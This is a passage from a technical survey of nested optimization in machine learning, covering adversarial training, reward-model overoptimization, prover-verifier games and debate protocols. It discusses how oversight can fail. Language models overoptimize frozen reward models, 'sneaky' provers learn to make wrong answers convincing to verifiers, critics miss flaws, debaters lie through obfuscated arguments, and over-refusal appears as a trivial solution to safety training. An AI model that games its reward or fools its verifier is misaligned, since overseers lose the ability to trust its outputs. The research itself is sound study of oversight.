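where $\eta$ is a random change within the range. One-step training with this penalty did not collapse even after 200 passes, or at values of $r$ up to 32. It came close to ten-step PGD, but it makes one-step training about three times slower. The penalty works by keeping the inner problem easy enough for a weak attacker to solve, an option that developers of other nested schemes could also consider.

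The cause of the curvature is still not fully clear. In a network with a single layer of four filters, Andriushchenko and Flammarion traced it to one filter that amplified noise, but they found no such filter in deep networks. Work listed in Five AI's *Research Publications* altered natural-image datasets and found that the structure of the data helps cause the collapse. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) argues that existing methods do not adequately explain the mechanism.

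### Gradient masking

Catastrophic overfitting is a case of gradient masking, in which a model's gradients stop leading an attacker to its errors although the errors remain. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) explains why one-step training invites it. The training objective has two very different kinds of global minimum. At one, the classifier resists every allowed change. At the other, which the paper calls degenerate, the one-step attack has become bad at finding the changes that work. *On Norm-Agnostic Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2019) writes the degenerate case as

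$$\ell(x, u+\delta_{\text{one-step}}, c) \;\ll\; \max_{|\delta_i|\le r} \ell(x, u+\delta, c).$$

This inequality relates the reported loss to the true worst case, so a large difference between them means high exploitability. The training loss doesn't distinguish the two minima.

Attacks computed from other models can reveal when a classifier's own gradients are misleading. The classifier that Mądry and colleagues trained on one-step attacks was 90.9% accurate against one-step changes computed from its own gradients, but only 64.2% accurate against changes computed from an ordinary classifier. An attacker with full access should do at least as well as one without it, so this result shows that the classifier's own gradients were misleading.

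*Ensemble Adversarial Training* augments the training data with perturbations computed from other, fixed models, so the classifier cannot weaken those attacks by altering its own gradients. Mądry and colleagues object that this doesn't protect against a PGD attacker with full access to the classifier. According to *Bilateral Adversarial Training* (2018), multi-step training avoids gradient masking, whereas many other published defences relied on it and gave a false sense of robustness.

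### Several worst changes at once

If the attacker finds a true maximum, that maximum is unique, and the loss is smooth, then the envelope theorem gives the correct outer gradient. Mądry and colleagues went further and stated, as a corollary, that a step against the gradient at any maximizer lowers the worst-case loss. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) showed that the corollary is false.

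A classifier with two weights and an attacker with one number is enough to see why:

$$f(x,\delta) = \tfrac12 x_1^2 + 2\delta x_2, \qquad -1 \le \delta \le 1.$$

The worst-case loss is $\varphi(x) = \tfrac12 x_1^2 + 2|x_2|$, which is lowest at $(0,0)$. At $x = (1,0)$, every $\delta$ is a maximizer and the worst-case loss is 0.5. If the attacker returns $\delta = 1$, the outer gradient is $(1,2)$. A descent step of size 0.1 then leads to $(0.9, -0.2)$, where the worst-case loss is 0.805. A step of any size $\eta > 0$ along this gradient raises the worst-case loss by $3\eta + \tfrac12\eta^2$.

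The proof wrongly assumes that if moving in one direction raises the worst-case loss, moving the opposite way must lower it. By Danskin's theorem, the slope of this loss in a given direction is the largest of the slopes at the different maximizers. In the direction $(1,2)$ that slope is 5, so the loss rises, as the proof correctly finds. In the direction $(-1,-2)$ the slope is 3, because the largest slope now comes from a different maximizer, $\delta = -1$, so the loss rises there too.

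The correct direction combines the gradients at several maximizers. *Decentralized Adversarial Training over Graphs* (2023) notes that, for a convex loss, the subgradients are exactly the weighted averages of the gradients at the maximizers. Averaging the gradients for $\delta = 1$ and $\delta = -1$ gives $(1,0)$, and a step of 0.1 against it lowers the worst-case loss to 0.405. Latorre and colleagues' method, Danskin's Descent Direction, finds several attacks on each input and searches for the best weighted average of their gradients. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) applies the same argument to text models.

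Multiple maximizers seem to be common. *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game* shows that searches from different starting points find clearly separate input changes with similar losses, as Mądry and colleagues had found. Exact ties are presumably rare, but near ties cause similar problems when steps are large. At $x = (1, 0.01)$ the maximizer is unique and the theorem applies, but a step of 0.1 raises the worst-case loss from 0.52 to about 0.79.

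The damage may be temporary. In the example, the next step of 0.1 uses $\delta = -1$ and leads to $(0.81, 0)$, where the worst-case loss is 0.33. If the attacker keeps returning an extreme value at each tie, $x_1$ shrinks steadily while $x_2$ jumps back and forth, and every other checkpoint has an extra loss of 0.4. Smaller steps reduce this extra loss proportionally.

The experimental results are also mixed. Latorre and colleagues report that their method gained robustness faster early in training on CIFAR-10, for networks with smooth activations and no batch normalization (a rescaling of each layer's outputs). For the more common networks with ReLU activations and batch normalization, PGD training did better, and they say current theory cannot explain this.

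*Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) notes that when a local search finds a suboptimal perturbation, the outer gradient there can be zero, so training stops even though the worst case could still improve.

### An attacker that maximizes the wrong loss

PGD attackers usually maximize cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier assigns to the correct label. But robustness is measured by counting errors. Suppose an attacker can choose between two changes to an image with three possible labels.

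| Change | Correct label | Other labels | Cross-entropy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.34 | 0.33 and 0.33 | 1.08 | Correct |
| Second | 0.45 | 0.50 and 0.05 | 0.80 | Error |

Even an attacker that maximizes cross-entropy perfectly can choose a change to the input that the classifier still labels correctly, and so miss another change that would fool it. Cevher describes an alternative in which the attacker tries each wrong label in turn and maximizes that label's score minus the correct label's score. The classifier still minimizes cross-entropy. In learning curves for ten-step attackers, this version avoided robust overfitting, a gradual loss of robustness on test images late in training.

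The two players then have different objectives, so the problem is bilevel and the response term need not vanish.

### Training against a specified attack

If nobody can compute the ideal attacker, a developer can instead write down the algorithm that the attacker will run and train against that. Fiez, Jin and colleagues (2021), in *Minimax Optimization with Smooth Algorithmic Adversaries*, replace the inner maximum with the output $A(x,z)$ of an algorithm, where $z$ is a random seed that sets, for example, the starting point:

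$$\min_x\; \mathbb{E}_z\big[f(x, A(x,z))\big].$$

The outer player differentiates through the attacker's steps. Because the attacker stops before its optimum, the response term is not zero, and including it improves the gradient estimate. Suppose the attacker takes five gradient steps of size 0.1 on $f = xy - \tfrac12 y^2$, starting from $y = 0$. The true slope of the worst case is $x$. The direct term alone gives $0.41x$, and adding the response term gives $0.65x$, which is as accurate as the direct term after ten steps.

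Fiez and colleagues prove that gradient descent reaches a nearly stationary point of this new objective if the attack algorithm is smooth, meaning that its output and the derivative of that output change gradually with $x$. Reaching accuracy $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^4$ gradient computations. A smoothed version of the objective falls almost steadily in expectation, so the run cannot settle into a cycle. The guarantee also covers an attacker who runs several algorithms and keeps the best result.

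In their experiments, the Dirac-GAN converged when the discriminator restarted near zero and took ten steps per round. It also converged without the response term, but more slowly, so the restart was enough to stop the cycling. On handwritten digits, classifiers trained with the response term resisted attacks with other step sizes and step counts better than those trained without it.

The theory has two practical gaps. First, the smoothness constants can grow exponentially with the number of attack steps. If each step multiplies them by 1.1, ten steps multiply them by 2.6 and a hundred by almost 14,000, although Fiez and colleagues saw no such growth in the experiment on digits. Second, clipping perturbations to the allowed range makes the algorithm non-smooth, so the guarantee does not cover standard PGD training. The experiment on digits omitted clipping.

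The larger limitation is that the guarantee covers only the attack used in training. In the double-peaked game, an attacker that always climbs from $y = 1$ leads the outer player to a point with a low reported loss and a high true worst-case loss. Catastrophic overfitting can also be seen as successful optimization against one particular attack. The one-step attack depends only on the signs of the gradient, which don't change when the weights change slightly enough, so its response term is zero almost everywhere. One-step training therefore already follows the exact gradient of its algorithm-specific objective, and that objective has the degenerate minimum. The tamper-resistant safeguards described earlier have the same limitation, because their training also used a specified attack.

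### Attackers that keep learning

An attacker that persists from batch to batch can lag as well as search badly. A mild form of this lag appears in "free" adversarial training, which Wong and colleagues compared with their own method. Free training updates the pixel changes and the weights from the same backward pass, repeats this several times on one batch, and carries the changes over to the next. Because the next batch contains different images, the carried-over changes provide little useful information. In the table of one-step results above, starting from the previous batch's change was slightly worse than starting at random.

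A learned attacker carries over much more from earlier images. *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning* (2020) describes versions of its method in which one neural network takes in any image and produces a distribution of changes for it, which avoids a separate search for each image. But the network's weights were trained against earlier versions of the classifier, and one network may be too small to represent the best change for every image. The paper's theorem assumes that the attacker solves the inner problem before each classifier update, which a few gradient steps don't ensure.

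For language models, a learned attacker is attractive because prompts are discrete text and searching for an attack on every training example takes a lot of compute. *Chasing Moving Targets* (Liu et al., 2025) trains attacker and defender together by reinforcement learning, with one model playing both roles and a reward model judging the results. The jointly trained defender was more robust on safety benchmarks than one trained against a fixed attacker. The attacker's prompts were also more varied than those of an attacker trained against a fixed defender.

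This is good evidence that a moving attacker is better than a fixed one. It does not show how close the moving attacker came to its best response, because a fixed attacker is a weak baseline. Liu and colleagues also prove that the defender responds safely to every prompt if self-play reaches a Nash equilibrium, but the cycling results above give no reason to assume it will. The attacker and defender also share weights, which makes a lagging attacker as hard to correct as the critic in the debate system of Kenton and colleagues.

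A purely adversarial reward also has a trivial solution. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against PGD, the networks gave every image the same label. A language model could similarly become safe by refusing every request, so training has to include harmless requests and reward useful answers to them.

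## Training critics and verifiers alongside the model they judge

A reward model is a network trained on human comparisons to predict how much people would like an answer. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train the reward model once, freeze it, and then train a language model to score well on it. Because the reward model, which is the inner player here, is never updated, nothing corrects its tracking error as the language model changes.

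### Frozen and refreshed reward models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023). They used a large "gold" reward model in place of people, trained smaller reward models on its labels, then froze the smaller models and optimized language models against them. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

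A one-dimensional example gives the same curve. Suppose an answer has a single feature $u$, such as how confident it sounds, and people value it at $u - u^2/4$. The language model's answers follow a normal distribution with mean $m$ and variance 1, and $m$ starts at 0. A straight line fitted to people's ratings of those first answers has slope 1, so the frozen reward model's score keeps rising with confidence. The true average value changes from its starting point by $m - m^2/4$. It peaks at $m = 2$, returns to its starting point at $m = 4$, and keeps falling after that.

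Now let the developers collect ratings of the model's current answers and fit the line again. The slope becomes $1 - m/2$, which is zero at $m = 2$, so training stops at the right place. Retraining on new outputs approximates the inner problem

$$\psi^*(\theta) = \arg\min_\psi\; \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta}\big[(r_\psi(a) - r(a))^2\big],$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the current language model, $r_\psi$ the reward model and $r$ the true value. The best reward model is the one that is most accurate on the answers the language model gives now.

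Refreshing the reward model too slowly brings back part of the problem. Let the slope $s$ move toward $1 - m/2$ at rate $b$ while $m$ moves at rate $a$ times $s$. With very small steps, $m$ approaches 2 without overshooting if $b$ is at least $2a$. If $b$ is half of $a$, $m$ reaches 2.6 before it turns back. Refreshing the reward model more often requires more human labels, so developers do it only occasionally.

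### Who commits first in a prover-verifier game

Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) proposed a different inner player in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*. A prover sends a message in support of the answer "yes", and a weaker verifier decides whether to believe it. The researchers analysed simultaneous and sequential versions of the game and found that only some have the desired equilibria.

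The outcome can depend on whether the prover or the verifier commits first. Suppose the right answer is "yes" for 60% of questions, and valid proofs exist for exactly those questions. The verifier can check a proof but can't answer a question alone. If the prover commits first, it can send a blank message every time. The verifier's best reply is to accept everything, which is right 60% of the time, and the prover always wins. If the verifier commits first, it can commit to accepting only valid proofs. The prover's best reply is to send a valid proof whenever one exists, so the verifier is always right.

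When the prover and verifier choose simultaneously, it is a Nash equilibrium for the prover to send blank messages and the verifier to accept everything. Training can get stuck there because a verifier that learns only from the prover's current messages never receives a proof, so its gradient doesn't push it to require one. To act as the leader, the verifier would need the response term in its gradient, which accounts for the proofs the prover would send if the verifier were stricter.

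Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to grade-school mathematics in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*. They first trained a verifier on solutions known to be right or wrong, then used reinforcement learning to train provers against it. A helpful prover was rewarded for correct solutions that the verifier scored highly, and a sneaky prover for incorrect solutions that it scored highly. They then trained a new verifier on the provers' outputs and repeated the cycle. Over the rounds, the verifier became harder to fool. People checking solutions under time pressure became more accurate on the helpful prover's work but less accurate on the sneaky prover's.

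The helpful prover solved about 60% of the problems, compared with 80% for a model trained purely for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues called this drop in accuracy the legibility tax.

### Restarting both sides every round

In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) try to avoid the legibility tax by splitting the prover's job between a solver and a translator. They train the solver only for correctness, then freeze it. The translator rewrites the solver's solutions for a small verifier and must keep the final answer. In its sneaky role, the translator is instead given the correct answer and must argue convincingly for a different one.

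In each round, the translator starts from its base model and trains against the latest verifier. A new verifier then starts from its own base model and learns to separate right from wrong solutions, using stored translator outputs from every round so far. Each round's outputs get twice the weight of the previous round's, so with three rounds stored, the newest gets 4/7 of the total weight.

Restarting removes the dependence on training history that warm-started networks showed in dataset distillation, except for the history contained in the stored outputs. It also lets each player train at length against a fixed opponent, so neither lags within a round as it would with single alternating steps.

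Each round requires a complete training run for each side, and Kim and Lee report only two rounds. Restarts also don't widen the search much. A trick that reinforcement learning from this base model rarely finds is likely to be missing from every round, just as a cold start from the wrong peak fails every time in the double-peaked game.

The translator kept the solver's answer in 99.8% of test cases, and accuracy was 57.0% before translation and 56.9% after. A prover trained in the older way scored 22.3%, though some of that gap may be because it had no room to reason before writing its proof. In the second round, the sneaky role needed more steps to find convincing wrong solutions, which suggests the verifier had become more robust. Nobody tested whether people found the translations easier to check.

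Kim and Lee also prove that the players behave as desired at every equilibrium of the verifier-leading game. The translator keeps the solver's answers, and the verifier accepts all the translator's correct solutions and rejects every possible wrong one. No wrong solution can pass because the sneaky role, which best-responds, would use any that the verifier accepted. In training, the verifier is reliable only against the tricks that the sneaky role has found. The verifier's update also has no response term, so it follows the translators it has seen instead of leading them. The rewards also differ when the solver is wrong, because the proof rewards the translator for making the wrong answer convincing, whereas training penalizes it for scoring well above average.

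### An adversarial critic with an outside check

*RLAC* (2025) trains a generator against a critic that names one likely fault in each output, such as a false statement in a biography or a test that a program would fail. An outside validator checks whether the fault is real. If it is, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the generator gets 0. Otherwise, the generator gets 1 and the critic gets 0. An ideal critic would name a real fault whenever there was one, so the generator could earn the reward only with flawless outputs.

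Both players learn by direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of preferred outputs relative to rejected ones. Early in training, the critic's objections were often trivial or mistaken, and the share of correct facts in the biographies fell from 65.3% to 64.1% before rising.

The researchers also ran the method with a frozen critic to find out what training the critic contributes. In the programming task, the share of the frozen critic's tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9% after three rounds, while the trained critic's share stayed above 39%. Better programs are unlikely to explain this gap, because the generator facing the trained critic ended up better, solving 93.3% of a standard set of problems compared with 92.1% for the one facing the frozen critic. The frozen critic had begun to repeat small variations of its earlier tests.

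The accuracy rate for the biographies hides the same weakness. Facts were correct 82.5% of the time with the frozen critic and 81.7% with the trained one, but the generator paired with the frozen critic had learned to write less. Its biographies contained 17.8 correct facts on average, compared with 19.6 for the untrained model and 21.6 for the generator paired with the trained critic.

These figures also show roughly how far the trained critic was from its best response. The final biographies still contained almost five false facts each, out of about 26, so a perfect critic could name a false one nearly every time. By round 16 the trained critic did so about 40% of the time, compared with about 18% for picking facts at random. The comparison is loose, because the error counts come from test topics and the critic's success rate comes from training, but the generator was still winning about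 60% of its games when a best-responding critic would have let it win very few.

Training the critic doesn't make up for a bad validator. When random labels replaced the validator's verdicts, the share of correct facts fell to 60.7%, below the untrained model's 61.9%.

### Critics rewarded for the actor's success

Other critics have the same objective as the actor. In *RL with Learnable Textual Feedback* (Singh, Sredharan and colleagues, 2026), an actor attempts a problem, a critic writes feedback, and the actor tries again. Both receive a reward of 1 if the second answer is correct. The method, Bi-NAC, treats the critic as the leader and the actor as the follower.

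Since the two players maximize the same function $L$, who leads makes no difference to the best result they could reach. The response term also vanishes at the actor's optimum, for the same reason as in a min-max game. If $\phi$ are the critic's parameters and $\theta$ the actor's, the critic's update in Bi-NAC is

$$\nabla_\phi L(\phi,\theta) + \lambda\big[\nabla_\phi L(\phi,\theta) - \nabla_\phi L(\phi,\theta^*)\big],$$

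where $\theta^*$ is the actor's best response. If the actor has reached it, the bracket is zero.

In practice, Singh and colleagues replace $\theta^*$ with a recent checkpoint of the actor. The bracket then measures how the critic's gradient has changed since that checkpoint, and the update extrapolates that change, much as optimistic updates do in the game $xy$. This may well be useful, but it doesn't use the actor's best response. The table gives a billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems.

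| Actor | Critic | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | Untrained | 35.4% |
| Untrained | Trained | 38.0% |
| Trained | Fixed generic advice | 39.6% |
| Trained | Trained, without the bracket | 41.8% |
| Trained | Trained, with the bracket | 46.6% |

Training both players helped, and the bracket added another 24 correct answers. One model playing both roles did as well as two separate models (46.8%). This is consistent with the two roles sharing a goal, since they don't pull the shared weights in opposite directions the way they do in debate.

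One of the paper's successful examples shows the limits of rewarding final answers. The problem defines a function that rounds numbers below 4 up and all others down, and asks for the sum of three values. The correct values are 2, 6 and 4, but after the critic's feedback, the actor computed 1, 7 and 4. The two errors cancelled, so the total was still 12 and the answer counted as correct.

Whether a lagging critic raises or lowers the actor's score depends on the critic's goal. A helpful critic that is undertrained gives the actor worse advice, so the actor scores lower than it could, whereas an adversarial critic that lags inflates the score. But a helpful critic can't replace an overseer, because its training objective favors anything that raises the reward, including errors that the reward fails to detect.

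Models with shared goals can still reach bad outcomes. In *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training*, Park, Cho and Lee (2026) train a searcher that collects documents and a generator that answers from them or abstains. The searcher earns a reward of 1 if the documents are sufficient and the generator doesn't abstain. The generator earns 1 for answering correctly from sufficient documents, or for abstaining when they are insufficient.

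Suppose the documents suffice for 40% of questions and the generator can answer half of those. Always answering earns 0.2 on average, while always abstaining earns 0.6. But if the generator always abstains, the searcher gets no reward whatever it finds, so it has no gradient to learn from. Park and colleagues counter this by adding irrelevant documents to sufficient sets, to train the generator to answer from messy evidence. They also tried rewarding the searcher only for finding sufficient documents. Search then improved quickly, but the generator got little better at using the documents.

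### Following the game's differential equation

Yu, Imani and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Critique-Revision Training for Reliable Structured LLM Generation*, train a generator to fill in tax forms and a verifier to challenge its entries. For each line, the verifier either stays silent or objects with a claim, an argument and evidence. If it objects, the generator keeps or revises its entry. The verifier earns 1 for objecting to a wrong entry or staying silent on a correct one, so its best response is to object exactly when the entry is wrong.

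The two players take turns updating with a form of GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which compares the rewards of several actions in the same situation and makes the better ones more likely. Yu and colleagues prove that these updates track the differential equation

$$\dot\phi = \nabla_\phi J_G(\phi,\theta), \qquad \dot\theta = \nabla_\theta J_V(\phi,\theta),$$

where $J_G$ and $J_V$ are the objectives of the generator and the verifier. Late in training, the parameters stay ever closer to a solution of this equation over any fixed stretch of its time. The proof requires step sizes that shrink to zero, but slowly enough that their sum is infinite.

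Updates can track the equation and still never converge. For the game $xy$, the solutions are circles. Suppose the players take simultaneous steps of size 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, which satisfy the condition on step sizes. Their distance from the equilibrium grows by a factor of about 1.9 in total, and they keep circling it forever. Each lap takes about 535 times as many steps as the one before, so the loss soon appears to stop changing.

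Under the theorem, an isolated, asymptotically stable limit point also has zero gradients for both players, as does any resting point of the equation. Zero gradients don't make the point a local Nash equilibrium, which requires a further condition on the curvature of each player's objective. Nor do they show that the verifier is good, since a verifier can be at a local optimum and still miss many errors. Yu and colleagues say the result doesn't guarantee an equilibrium after finitely many steps, and their own runs lasted at most 30 steps.

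The test results suggest that the verifier was far from its best response. With the larger of two models, it accepted wrong entries on 30% of all lines, or about 70% of the wrong first entries. With the smaller model, it missed about 86%. The larger model's final accuracy was 57%, compared with 55% for the best method that trained only a generator. Entries that were correct from the start and were never revised made up 56% of the larger model's lines, so successful revisions account for only about one percentage point, and most of the benefit must have come from better first entries.

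### Bilevel reinforcement learning

Refreshing a reward model makes it the follower, because it adapts to what the language model now writes. Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reverse the roles in *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning*. The reward model leads, the language model follows by maximizing the reward, and the outer objective measures how well the reward model predicts human preferences between the language model's outputs. Changing the reward model changes the language model, which changes the answers people compare. This effect is the response term, and ordinary refreshing ignores it.

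Zeng and colleagues estimate it with a penalty method like the one described for meta-learning, which here needs two copies of the policy. Everything updates in a single loop, but the leader's steps shrink faster than the followers'. After $k$ steps, the ratio of the followers' step size to the leader's has grown in proportion to $k^{0.4}$, or 100-fold after 100,000 steps.

The guaranteed convergence is slow: the bound on the smallest squared gradient seen so far falls roughly as $k^{-1/10}$, so reducing it tenfold takes ten billion times as many steps. With a fixed bonus for randomness in the policies, the same reduction takes a thousand times as many steps, but the method then solves a different problem. The proof also assumes a finite number of states, a separate parameter for every action in every state, and an invertible matrix of second derivatives. The last condition can't hold for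 the paper's softmax policies, because adding the same constant to all the parameters of one state leaves the policy unchanged. Fixing one parameter per state would remove this particular obstacle.

*Bilevel Policy Optimization with Nyström Hypergradients* (Prakash, He and colleagues, 2026) makes the actor the leader and a value critic the follower. The critic predicts the total future reward from each state rather than writing critiques. The critic takes many steps for each actor step, and the actor's gradient includes the response term. In a one-step decision problem, ordinary simultaneous updates cycled even with a faster critic, while updates with the response term converged.

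The conjugate gradient method, the usual way to compute that term, sometimes made massive errors because the critic's curvature matrix was badly conditioned. Prakash and colleagues instead built an approximation from a random sample of the matrix's columns. Their convergence proof covers only critics that are linear in their parameters, and their experiments use simulated control tasks, with no language models.

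| Design | Leader | Updates | Source of truth in training | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and Lee | Verifier in theory, neither side in training | Full training runs in turn, from base models | Known answers | 56.9% accuracy, 57.0% before translation |
| *RLAC* | Generator | Generator and critic once per round | Fact checks or program tests | 88.9% of facts correct, against 86.7% when a method checked every fact |
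| Singh and colleagues | Critic | Some actor steps, then some critic steps | Known answers | 46.6% on MATH-500, against 36.6% without a critic |
| Park and colleagues | Neither | One joint update of shared weights | Known answers | 47.2% average accuracy, against 45.6% for the best rivals |
| Yu and colleagues | Neither | One step each | Correct tax forms | 57% accuracy, against 55% |
| Zeng and colleagues | Reward model | One step each, with a growing ratio of step sizes | Human preferences | Better solutions than comparable methods on a grid game and short tweets |
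| Prakash and colleagues | Actor | Many critic steps per actor step | Simulator rewards | Better than PPO, a standard method, on several control tasks and level on the rest |

*RLAC* reached its result with less than a fifth of the fact checks the exhaustive method needed, which is a strong practical argument for a trained critic. But all seven designs depend on labels or checks from outside the game. They provide little evidence about the tasks people proposed debate for, where nobody can tell whether the critic is right.

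### Solving the inner problem on paper

In one common setting the follower's best response has a formula, so there is nothing to track. Suppose the language model maximizes reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[r(a)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The solution multiplies each answer's reference probability by a factor that grows with its reward:

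$$\pi^*(a) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}.$$

The constant $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Computing it would mean summing over every possible answer. DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids this by solving the formula for the reward:

$$r(a) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)} + \beta\log Z.$$

In the Bradley–Terry model of human choice, the probability that people prefer one answer to another depends only on the difference between their rewards, so $\beta\log Z$ cancels. Developers can then fit the language model directly to the comparisons by minimizing

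$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(a^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^+)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(a^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^-)}\right),$$

where $a^+$ is the preferred answer, $a^-$ the rejected one and $\sigma$ the logistic function. The separate reward model and the loop that trains a policy against it both disappear.

This works only if people choose as the Bradley–Terry model predicts and the network can represent the ideal policy. It also doesn't solve the problem of outdated data, since comparisons from an older model may not cover what the new one writes. Suppose training cuts the probabilities of $a^+$ and $a^-$ to a tenth of their values and moves the probability they lose to a third answer that nobody has rated. The loss for this comparison stays the same. New comparisons of the current model's outputs would reveal the third answer, but would make the data depend on the policy again. *RLAC*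 uses DPO for both players but still has to alternate, because its labels similarly depend on the current opponent.

*Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (Wu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) also solves an adversary's problem exactly. Its data rank $K$ answers to each prompt, and an adversary may replace the recorded ranking with the worst possible one with probability $\rho$. There are $K!$ rankings, or 40,320 for eight answers, but the worst one lists the answers from the lowest current score to the highest, so a single sort finds it. For three answers with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the loss is 0.72 if the recorded ranking agrees with the scores and 3.72 if it reverses them. With $\rho = 0.1$, the robust loss for the ranking that agrees is $0.9 \times 0.72 + 0.1 \times 3.72$, or about 1.02.

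Because the sort is exact, this inner player is always at its optimum, but it can only reorder answers already on the list, not add new ones. Wu, Qian and colleagues prove convergence to the global optimum when the lists are fixed and the policy's log probabilities are linear in its parameters, apart from normalization. When the current policy generates the lists, the objective is no longer convex, and they prove only convergence to a nearly stationary point of a smoothed version of the objective.

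## Debate training and the critic's best response

No formula gives the best critique of an argument, so developers of a debate system have to train a critic or search for strong critiques. Debate theory assumes they succeed. Irving and colleagues build on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and their main theorem covers only players who never make a mistake.

### What optimal play requires

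The theorem concerns PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. With optimal play, a debate can settle any such problem even if the judge can do only quick checks. For example, Alice and Bob might debate how many primes are below a huge number $x$. Alice states the count up to $x$ and the count up to $x/2$. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one of the halves must be wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in two, and they continue until they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test. If $x$ has 100 digits, this takes about 330 rounds.

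Bob has to name a false half every time. If he picks a true one even once, Alice can tell the truth from then on and win with a wrong total. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that no practical system will play optimally. They hope that players close to the optimum will also be honest, but call this hope "far from a solid argument". They also describe a possible cycle in which both players become honest, forget how to expose lies, and then one of them starts lying again.

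The players also have to be about equally strong, because a much stronger Alice could tell lies that Bob can't refute. Even equal strength may not be enough. Suppose Alice claims that a number is prime when it is the product of two huge primes. She splits the range of possible factors into intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob can use a fast test to learn that the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, so he doesn't know which interval to challenge. He would win by challenging the right one, but no feasible amount of training would teach him to find it. Beth Barnes described this "obfuscated arguments problem" in 2020.

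### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the rules so that Bob no longer has to locate the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into $q$ subclaims. Bob, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. They repeat this for the chosen subclaim until a human can judge what remains. Alice gains only if she identifies the direction of Bob's error. In the factoring example, Bob can give each interval a $1/q$ chance of containing the factor. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so she has no large error to point to.

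An honest Alice needs arguments that survive small doubts. A step of the argument is $\rho$-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most $\epsilon$,

$$\Pr[\text{conclusion changes}] \le \rho\,\epsilon.$$

For example, suppose a drug works if most of nine studies support it, and six do. Overturning the majority means reversing at least two of the six. Reversing two of the six at random changes each one's result with probability 1/3 and always changes the conclusion, so $\rho = 3$. If only five studies supported the drug, reversing one would be enough, and $\rho$ would be 5.

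An honest Alice who has a stable argument and can answer all of its subclaims earns at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ on average, where $d$ is the number of levels in the argument. For any fixed Alice, some Bob of limited size can hold her average payoff to at most

$$\frac{\Pr[\text{Alice's answer is correct}]}{\rho^{d+1}} + \eta,$$

where $\eta$ is a small slack that shrinks as Bob gets bigger. If Alice's arguments are unstable, Bob can still defeat the false ones, but he may defeat true ones too. An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem because of the way it defined stability, and a revision in July 2026 corrected it.

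These bounds lead to a Stackelberg equilibrium with Alice as leader. If suitable arguments almost always exist, Alice answers more than $1-5\epsilon$ of the questions correctly, as long as each player's payoff is within $\epsilon/\rho^{d+1}$ of the best it could get. With $\rho = 3$, three levels and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the theorem guarantees 95% accuracy if Bob's payoff is within about 0.00012 of what his best response would earn. The payoff from the last round alone can range from $-1$ to 1, so it would be very hard to confirm that a trained critic was that close.

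Bob also has to respond to the current Alice. The proof holds Alice fixed and corrects Bob's probabilities by gradient descent until she can no longer tell them from the truth. If Alice changes, the proof requires a new Bob. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend updating Bob several times for every update to Alice, which is the same remedy as taking extra inner steps. The bound on Bob's size also contains a factor of $q\,2^{3q}$, which is about 1.2 billion for nine subclaims.

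*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives Bob a strategy that doesn't depend on a particular Alice. Alice states which subclaims are true. Bob can win by showing that her argument is too sensitive to small errors. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities he can compute from the argument itself. Suppose Alice says that six of nine studies support a drug, but most of the nine don't. Then at least two of her six are false, so Bob has at least a one in three chance of picking a false one. If the odds are the same at each of three levels, he catches her at least once in 27 debates on average, and over 100 debates he has about a 98% chance of catching her at least once.

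This strategy works whatever Alice does, so a critic that has learned it no longer needs to track her strategy. Li and colleagues say such strategies are much easier to train for than Stackelberg equilibria, which is plausible, but their paper contains no training experiments. Both protocols also treat human judgement as a fixed function of the final question, so wording can't change the verdict. Neither theory therefore covers a critic that learns to manipulate its judge.

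### How a missed flaw changes the reward

Suppose a model can answer a problem with a long, correct solution or with a neat shortcut that hides a flaw. The table gives the chance that the judge accepts each answer against four critics.

| Critic | Correct solution | Flawed shortcut | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the flaw | 80% | 20% | Correct solution |
| Misses the flaw | 80% | 90% | Flawed shortcut |
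| Bluffs against every answer | 10% | 10% | Neither |
| Bluffs, but also names real flaws | 30% | 10% | Correct solution |

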